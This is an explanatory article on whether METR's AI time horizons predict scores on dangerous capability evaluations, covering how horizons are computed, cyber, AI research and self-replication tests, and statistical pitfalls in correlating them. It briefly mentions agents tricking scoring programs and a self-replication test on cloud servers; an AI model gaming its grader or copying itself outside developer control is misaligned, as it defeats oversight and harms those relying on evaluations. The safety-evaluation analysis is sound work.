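# Do AI time horizons predict scores on dangerous capability evaluations?

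## What do time horizons and dangerous capability evaluations measure?

An AI agent's time horizon expresses its ability as a length of human working time. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since plotted the horizons of dozens of models against their release dates.

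A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the time horizon, noted that many frontier AI companies have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

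Dangerous capability evaluations cover many different abilities, and each evaluation needs its own tasks and experts. If a time horizon, which is a single number, predicted how models score on tests of hacking, AI research and autonomous operation, a developer or regulator could use it to track several risks at once. If those abilities don't improve together, a time horizon could make a dangerous model look safe, or a safe model look dangerous.

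### How METR computes a horizon

METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on each task. They generally work from the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks in the suite it analyses, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

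Then the agent attempts the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. METR ran each agent about eight times per task for the 2025 paper and now runs it six times. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to success or failure. If a task has a graded score, METR uses a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and check that the agent had a large enough token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and produce while working.

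The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses logistic regression, which here gives the probability of success as a function of the task's length on a logarithmic scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and the regression estimates β and h separately for each agent. The steepness β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which that probability is 50%, because the exponent is zero when t equals h.

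Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. Its odds of success are even on a two-hour task, and each doubling of task length multiplies them by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. On a four-hour task, the odds are 0.55 to 1, a 35% chance of success. Even on an eight-hour task, four times its horizon, the odds are 0.30 to 1, a 23% chance.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the agent reaches when the task is ln 4 / β doublings shorter than h. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five. The agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of about 24 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. They did not have enough tasks to measure horizons at higher success rates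 such as 95%.

A middling success rate, like the 23% in this example, depends mostly on which tasks an agent can do and much less on luck in each run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, every run had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Ten tries at the same task are therefore less likely to bring at least one success than the 93% chance that ten independent tries would give. The difference matters for something like a cyberattack,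 where one success may be enough.

### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. They measure the task's difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would work through several drafts.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split up. In debugging a complex system, for instance, each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

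An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do everything in an eight-hour working day, or any particular share of jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR times people who have no prior context for the task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of real issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

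METR measures time horizons mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For risk, the most important misreading is to treat these horizons as a measure of general ability. When METR estimated horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth but different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A software horizon of twelve hours therefore doesn't show how well the same model would do other kinds of work.

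### The task suites

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks from three sources. The largest was HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), with 97 tasks that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same paper, describes them as a mix of cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66, called software atomic actions, to cover steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, because early models could do little else.

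In one of the shortest tasks, the agent has to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

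Models soon outgrew this suite. Most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged, so METR had to build much longer ones. The first revision of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. The new mix of tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

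Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. This is because the regression needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes to locate the task length at which success drops to 50%. Once a model passes nearly everything, that length falls in a range where the suite has few or no tasks, and small changes in the data can shift the estimate by many hours.

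METR released a harder set of tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results for public models that are relevant to how much AI could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new tests include more open-ended work, along with tasks whose estimated human times are much longer than before.

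### The latest horizons and the doubling time

The table gives 50% horizons from the Time Horizon 1.1 period. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher. The Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party page that tracks METR's numbers.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
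|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range | Metavert |

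In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so later listings differ slightly. For example, Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours. The widening intervals around the estimates matter more than this correction. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower bound, and Cotra declined to take the central estimate literally.

How fast time horizons grow depends on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. On Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (just under three months) for models since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that treating the human timings differently changed doubling times by less than 10% but changed individual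 horizons much more.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal took both figures from The Information, a technology news site, not directly from METR. They are still plausible, since 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the two rates METR published for Time Horizon 1.1. Newsroom America mistakenly gives four months as the finding of METR's original plot, when the 2025 paper reported seven.

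### Three families of dangerous capability evaluation

Cyber evaluations test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The most common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, borrowed from hacking competitions. The agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or server to recover a hidden string of text, called the flag. The score is usually the share of exercises solved. In more elaborate tests, the agent attacks a simulated company network through a long sequence of steps, and the score is the number of steps it completes.

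AI research evaluations test how well a model can build and improve AI systems. The concern is that a model good at this work could speed up the development of its own successors. In one RE-Bench problem, for example, the agent gets a script for training a language model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the outcome. The score depends on the script's speed and is compared with human experts' scores on the same problem. When research work has no such measurable outcome, people have to judge it, as METR's staff did when they rated evaluations that AI models had designed.

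Autonomy evaluations test whether a model can operate, obtain resources or copy itself without human help. Kwa and colleagues listed self-replication outside human control among the dangerous things a sufficiently capable AI could do. In a simple test, the evaluator gives the agent access to a cloud computing account and tells it to set up a working copy of a model on a new server. The evaluator may record only whether the copy runs, or give credit for each stage, such as renting the machine and transferring the files.

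None of these scores uses the same unit as the time horizon. A success rate runs from 0 to 100% and depends on how hard the test's designers made the tasks, while a horizon has no upper limit and grows by doubling. If an agent's horizon goes from two hours to four, its score might rise from 20% to 60% on one cyber test but only from 96% to 98% on another that was already too easy to distinguish strong models. Step counts are also hard to interpret, because an agent that completes ten of 30 steps may be a third of the way through, or may have done all the easy steps and stopped at the first serious obstacle. Expert ratings depend on who the experts are and what standard they use.

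So no formula converts a twelve-hour horizon into a probability of taking over a network. Researchers can still check whether models with longer horizons also score higher on a dangerous capability evaluation, and how far individual models deviate from that trend. They have to watch for overlap between the tasks used in the two measurements, since METR's horizon suite includes cybersecurity tasks and all of RE-Bench.

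## What can make a correlation across models misleading?

Researchers usually test whether time horizons predict scores on a dangerous capability evaluation by treating each model as one data point. They plot the models' horizons against their scores and calculate a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the two go together. The coefficient can be high even when the two abilities have no direct connection, or low even when they are strongly connected.

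### Correlation with models as data points

The usual coefficient is Pearson's r, which measures how close the points come to lying on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the horizon of model i, yᵢ is its score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across all models. The top of the fraction is large when models with above-average horizons also have above-average scores, and the bottom scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. If r is 1, all the points lie on one rising line, and if r is 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one measure from the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.9 corresponds to 81% and an r of 0.5 to 25%.

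Horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to take their logarithms before calculating r. Suppose five models have horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours and solve 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the exercises on a cyber test. With logarithms, r is exactly 1, but with hours it is only 0.93 because the points form a curve.

Spearman's rank correlation avoids this choice of units. It replaces each value with the model's rank, from lowest to highest, and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. The five models have the same order on both measures, so their rank correlation is 1 whether the horizons are in hours or doublings. But ranks ignore distance, so a model that barely beats the next one counts the same as one that is far ahead.

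Both coefficients are imprecise when there are few models. METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for 14 models when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. With 14 points, a measured r of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.78. Even that range is too narrow, because successive models from one company probably share much of their training data and methods and so are not fully independent data points.

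### The shared time trend

Nearly every measure of AI ability has risen over the past few years, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age.

Suppose time horizons double every four months, and scores on a cyber test rise by one unit per doubling. Individual models deviate from each trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling in horizon and half a unit in score. The two deviations are independent, so a model with an unusually long horizon for its release date is no more likely than any other to be unusually good at hacking.

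Over 24 months, horizons double six times. If releases are evenly spread, the trend contributes a variance of 6²/12 = 3 to each measure, and the scatter adds 0.5² = 0.25. The two measures share only the trend, so r = 3 / 3.25, or about 0.92. Over six months, horizons double only 1.5 times, so the trend contributes a variance of 1.5²/12, or about 0.19. The correlation falls to 0.19 / 0.44, or about 0.43, only because the period is shorter.

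The detrended correlation is the correlation that remains after removing the effect of release date from both scores. To calculate it, researchers fit a line to each measure against release date, note how far each model lies above or below the two lines, and correlate those deviations. In this example the result is 0, however long the period. The same number comes from three ordinary correlations, where t stands for release date:

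r_detrended = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

Over 24 months, horizons and cyber scores each correlate with release date at 0.96. The product of those two correlations is 0.92, the same as the correlation between horizons and scores, so the correlation left after controlling for release date is about zero. Release date also predicts cyber scores better (0.96) than horizons do (0.92), so a forecast of a new model's cyber score could use its release date and leave out METR's measurements.

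Now suppose the two abilities have something in common besides the trend, and half of the variance in the scatter is shared. The table compares the two cases.

| Release dates | r if the scatter is unrelated | r if half of the scatter is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over 24 months | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Spread over 12 months | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Spread over 6 months | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Date removed | 0 | 0.50 |

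Across two years of models, the ordinary correlation is nearly the same whether or not the time horizon adds information about hacking beyond what the release date provides. With 14 models and a true correlation of 0.92, the measured correlation could fall anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.97 by chance. A correlation above 0.9 across several years of models is therefore close to useless for telling the two cases apart.

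Detrending can also remove too much. Release date stands in for things that change over time, such as training compute and the quality of training methods. If improvements in these raise both time horizons and hacking skill, the shared rise is a real connection, not a coincidence. The correlation with the trend included is useful for forecasting next year's best models, as long as the trend lasts. But only the detrended correlation is relevant to deciding which of two models released in the same month needs stricter safeguards.

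Removing a straight-line trend can leave a misleading correlation if the pace of progress changed. Horizons have doubled faster since about 2024. If cyber scores sped up at the same time, a straight line would fit neither measure, and models from the same period would deviate from both lines in the same direction. The detrended correlation would then be positive even if the scatter around the true trends was unrelated. Researchers can avoid this by using only models from a period with a steady pace, or by fitting curves instead of lines. The choice of curve seems to matter less for past data than for forecasts. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit about equally well, with similar values for the past but very different forecasts.

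### Overlap between the two tests

A time horizon based partly on hacking tasks will correlate with a hacking test because both measure hacking ability. Suppose hacking tasks contribute a quarter of a suite's total score, and hacking ability is unrelated to everything else in the suite. If scores on the two parts vary equally across models, the total score still correlates with hacking ability at 0.32, or at 0.71 if hacking tasks contribute half.

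In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous shash42 looked at which tasks determined the horizons of leading models in 2025. Those horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Six of the 14 took people between two and four hours, and most of those six were capture-the-flag hacking contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of those between two and four, which helped lower its horizon to 59 minutes. The post suggests that Anthropic, the model's developer, may have avoided training it to hack. If that guess is right, the model's horizon was short partly because it did poorly on hacking tasks.

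With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon, and a developer could use HCAST's published task descriptions to decide what to train for. The post argues that companies already train heavily on hacking contests and machine learning problems for their own reasons, so METR's suite mostly covers what they are trying to improve. It doesn't accuse any company of using the descriptions to target the suite.

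Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the suite but didn't change the kind of tasks in it, since the new ones all came from HCAST. Leading models' horizons are also now longer than the one-to-four-hour range, so they depend on performance on the longest tasks, which are still scarce. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

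Some of the longest tasks are AI research problems from RE-Bench, and they can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated horizons without the public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the suite and include all five of its remaining RE-Bench problems. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

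The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On a problem about training a small language model to chat, Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three other RE-Bench problems, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at making programs run better or faster. Even so, a few problems accounted for about three-quarters of a doubling, more than the typical scatter in the worked example. In a plot of METR horizons against RE-Bench scores, this one strength would raise Opus 4.6 on both axes.

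The overlap with AI research probably grew in METR's November 2026 update, because Kinniment and colleagues focused on AI research tasks. According to Newsroom America, the update also includes a task in which models score philosophical arguments, which has little in common with hacking.

Overlap is most damaging when the same tasks appear in both measurements, because a lucky run, a faulty scoring program or a leaked solution can then raise both results at once. If a horizon suite and a cyber evaluation contain different capture-the-flag contests, they don't share these errors, but they still test the same skill. The correlation can still show whether METR's published horizon predicts a cyber score, but it is weaker evidence that hacking ability comes with general software ability, because the horizon itself partly measures hacking.

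Researchers can test for overlap by removing the shared tasks and recalculating the horizon, as METR did with its public tasks. METR publishes its data, so outsiders can do this too. Removing tasks makes the estimate noisier, especially at the top of the range, where it depends heavily on each long task.

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that METR's 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Better results on a model's hardest tasks can lower its 80% horizon by making the curve less steep. So if both horizons correlate with a cyber score, that is closer to one finding than two.

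Horizons from other benchmarks may also be less independent than they look. In a comment on Transformer, an AI news site, a critic of METR's graph argued that many of these benchmarks rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, have similarly unrealistic tasks and are targets for developers' training. The comment gives no measurements, but its logic is sound, because benchmarks that share a flaw don't independently confirm a result.

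### Noise

Measurement error usually pushes correlations towards zero. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who devised the rank correlation, also worked out by how much:

r observed = r true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Measurement error makes the correlation between two abilities look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences rather than error, and it equals the correlation expected between two independent measurements of the same models. Suppose the abilities measured by the time horizon and a cyber score have a true correlation of 0.9, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the horizon and 0.8 for the cyber score. The observed correlation would then be 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.62. The horizon would appear to account for 39% of the variation in cyber scores (r²), when the true figure is 81%.

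Measured horizons are noisy even when the tasks and models stay the same. Before it adopted Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured five models on the original tasks with two different systems for running evaluations. The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose by only 5%, from 56 to 59 minutes. But the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. These last two changes are each about a third, or around half a doubling. Cyber scores have similar problems because they depend on choices such as the token budget.

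Confidence intervals show more uncertainty because they also account for the choice of tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. If this is a 95% interval and the error is normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 0.9 doublings, nearly twice the scatter in the worked example.

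Suppose all the models in a six-month period had errors that large, and their true horizons differed only because of the trend. The reliability of their measured horizons would be about 0.18, so even if true horizons correlated perfectly with a perfectly measured cyber score, the observed r would be only 0.42. This calculation overstates the problem because every model attempts the same tasks, so some of the error is shared. If METR happened to choose unusually easy long tasks, every strong model's horizon would be too long, which would distort comparisons between those models less than the intervals suggest.

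A robustness check that ErnestScribbler published in November 2026 centers on the difference between errors that affect all models and errors that affect only one. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through the calculation. The doubling time hardly changed, and the confidence intervals of individual horizons became 14% wider. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

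If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, every point is shifted the same distance to the right on a logarithmic scale, and r doesn't change. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if that whole range reflected differences between models, their horizons would shift relative to one another by only about a fifth of a doubling. The factor of 2.3 does matter a great deal for claims that models become dangerous at a particular number of hours.

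ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. This bias would affect models unequally and distort the growth rate as well as the horizons. Only METR has the data to check for it.

Measurement noise weakens a correlation most after detrending. Suppose models' true deviations from the trend have a standard deviation of half a doubling, and measurement error has the same standard deviation. Across 24 months of releases, reliability (the share of variance that is real) is 3.25 / 3.5, or 0.93, because the trend supplies most of the real variation. With the trend removed, reliability drops to 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. If both measures are equally noisy and the true deviations match perfectly, the detrended correlation will still be only about 0.5. A weak detrended correlation is poor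 evidence that two abilities are only weakly related, unless the researchers show that their measurements are precise enough to detect a strong correlation.

Spearman's formula can be reversed to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(reliability of X × reliability of Y). This works only if the reliabilities are well known and the errors in the two measures are unrelated. With only a few models and noisy scores, the estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The formula also fails when the two measures share tasks, because shared errors raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

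### Saturation and a narrow range of models

As a test becomes saturated, the score differences that reflect ability shrink among strong models, but the noise remains. On a cyber test with 40 exercises, a model that solves 95% of such exercises on average has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so scores of 93% and 98% could easily come from equally capable models. If horizons keep rising while every cyber score is just below 100%, the correlation falls, even if hacking ability is still improving as fast as before.

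Horizons also become erratic near the top of METR's suite. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 to count its few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed the 50% line later. On a saturated suite, a model's horizon can therefore depend on careless mistakes in tasks that take a person a few minutes.

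A narrow range of abilities has a similar effect on correlations even when a test isn't saturated. In the discussion below *How to game the METR plot*, readers examined how closely the time tasks take humans predicts the average success of AI agents, with tasks as the data points. Across the whole original suite, r² was 0.83. Without the very short software atomic actions, it fell to 0.51. The squared Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, fell similarly, from 0.82 to 0.50. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range should lower the correlation. If every task took humans 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the differences in success between tasks, and r² would be zero no matter how strong the relationship was over a wider range.

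The same thing happens when the data points are models. METR concentrates on notable releases, so a plot of its recent measurements leaves out most small and cheap models, and the rest are close together in ability. Adding older models widens the range and raises r, but only by bringing back the time trend. A better sample would cover a wide range of ability within a short period, such as small and large models released in the same three months. This would rule out release dates as the cause of a high correlation and a narrow range of ability as the cause of a low one.

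### The problem of scale

Pearson's r and detrending with a straight line both treat the step from a two-minute horizon to a four-minute one as equal to the step from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI's ability together from the pattern of successes and failures, and then compared each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes people. METR's model requires difficulty to rise by the same amount with each doubling of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed that amount to vary.

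Over most of the range, the average difficulty of a task for AI rose fairly steadily with the time it takes a person, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Growth in a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The new curves also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the baseline did, on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

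The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which mainly date from the GPT-4 period. Some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, while the estimates for the strongest models hardly changed. A correlation that includes models from 2023 and 2024 is therefore more vulnerable to this problem than one limited to models from 2026. The problem could also recur for tasks longer than 30 hours, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time beyond that point. In some fields, human time is a poor guide to difficulty at any task length. For example, METR found that it barely predicted AI success on video understanding.

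Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each AI an ability score that doesn't use the conversion into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons (in doublings) almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.996. Shash42 had earlier reproduced METR's exponential trend from each model's average success rate and the spread of task lengths, without knowing which tasks each model had passed. A horizon in doublings is therefore close to an overall score on METR's suite, expressed in units of time. A correlation between horizons and cyber scores mainly shows that models that solve more of METR's tasks also solve more hacking exercises. It isn't evidence that the ability to work on long tasks makes a model good at hacking.

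Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. Degrees on a thermometer mark equal increases in heat, but points on a mathematics exam don't mark equal increases in ability. Someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but not 50% better, and the step from four to six may be larger or smaller than the step from six to eight.

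Lewis applies this to horizons. METR's corrected 50% horizons were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the gain between these two models, released within months of each other, would exceed all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale makes the numbers more believable, and Lewis suggests this is because the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. On that scale, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's suite, but nothing shows that six points always represent the same gain in ability.

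The same argument applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. To convert benchmark scores into capability, Epoch assumes that scores rise with capability along a particular S-shaped curve. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores just as well but would place the models at different distances from one another.

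Two measures can also correlate because they share a distortion. Horizons and the ECI both appear to speed up around 2024, but Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could explain both accelerations, in which case they wouldn't independently confirm that AI progress accelerated. In METR's suite, the acceleration appears roughly where models finish the very short tasks and HCAST becomes the main test. HCAST's tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the multi-step reasoning that newer models are trained for. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and some of it can be interpreted in other ways. If the explanation is right, part of the strong correlation between horizons and the ECI comes from how people build tests.

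### What survives if only rankings are reliable

Lewis accepts that the order of models is much more reliable than the distances between them, and METR's data support this. When METR announced Time Horizon 1.1, it listed old and new horizons for seven models. Some had changed by more than half, but the order of the seven stayed the same. The five models that METR ran on two evaluation systems also kept their order. These are easy cases because the models span several years and the tasks were mostly the same. The order of two models released a month apart is much less certain. Replacing ECI scores with ranks also loses little information, since Lewis found that the scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97.

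Researchers who trust only rankings can still say which of two models did better on a test and use Spearman's correlation. They can also identify a model that ranks tenth by horizon but second at hacking, which may matter most for safety. But they can't draw conclusions about amounts, such as that one model is twice as capable as another, that progress is accelerating, or that another doubling of the horizon will add ten points to a cyber score. They also can't rely on the exact size of a residual, the gap between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its horizon.

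The time trend is still a problem for rankings, because newer models tend to rank higher on everything. One way to handle it is to compare only pairs of models released close together and count how often the one with the longer horizon also has the higher cyber score. If horizons carry no information beyond the release date, this should happen in about half the pairs. For normally distributed scores, a detrended correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 86% of pairs and one of 0.5 to 67%, which means the model with the longer horizon would have the lower cyber score in one pair out of three.

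A safety threshold based on how models rank also avoids errors in the human timings. Those timings could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would affect a rule that applies to any model with a horizon above 12 hours. If the rule instead applies to any model that outperforms Claude Opus 4.6 on the same suite, it needs only the order of the two models, though it fails once both pass nearly every task.

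## Is there a general factor behind AI benchmark scores?

If one underlying ability drove AI models' scores on almost every test, a time horizon could predict scores on hacking or AI research evaluations even if it was measured on entirely different tasks. Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether people have such a general ability, and AI researchers now apply their methods to benchmark scores.

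### General intelligence in people

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. For instance, someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at rotating shapes in their head. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

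Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, produced these correlations. His work led to factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between tests. In people, the largest factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test performance. Psychologists call it a general factor because nearly every test depends on it to some degree.

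A general factor is useful even if nobody knows what causes it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a single mental capacity that makes people good at tests. The statistical summary is well established, but psychologists still dispute whether the mental capacity exists. The same distinction applies to AI models.

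### How principal component analysis works

Many studies of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis. It starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark.

1. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, benchmarks with widely spread scores would dominate the result.
2. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights that make these totals differ as much as possible between models, while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. The totals are the first principal component.
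3. Find another set of weights in the same way, but require the new totals to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Repeat until there are as many components as benchmarks.
4. Divide each component's variance by the number of benchmarks. The result is the share of all the variation in the table that the component accounts for.

Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7. The best weights are equal, and the first component has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 out of a total of 3, or 80%. For k benchmarks that all correlate at r, the first component's share is:

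share = r + (1 − r) / k

The first component's share of the variance is close to the average correlation between benchmarks when there are many of them. With only a few, the share overstates how related they are, because even five completely unrelated benchmarks would have a first component with a 20% share. Chance correlations in a small group of models raise it further. To allow for this, researchers shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real connection between benchmarks, and check whether the components in the real table are larger than those in the shuffled one.

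### How closely AI benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a category for everything else. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time when they share a category and about 75% of the time when they don't. A model's coding scores therefore predict its mathematics ranking nearly as well as they predict its ranking on another coding test.

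Some of these correlations rest on very little data. Epoch AI kept benchmarks only if every pair had at least five models in common, but random rankings of five models reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The shared time trend also inflates some of the results, as Epoch AI warns. METR's time horizons are an extreme case because they cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. By comparison, Fiction.liveBench, a long-document reading test, covers only models released since December 2024.

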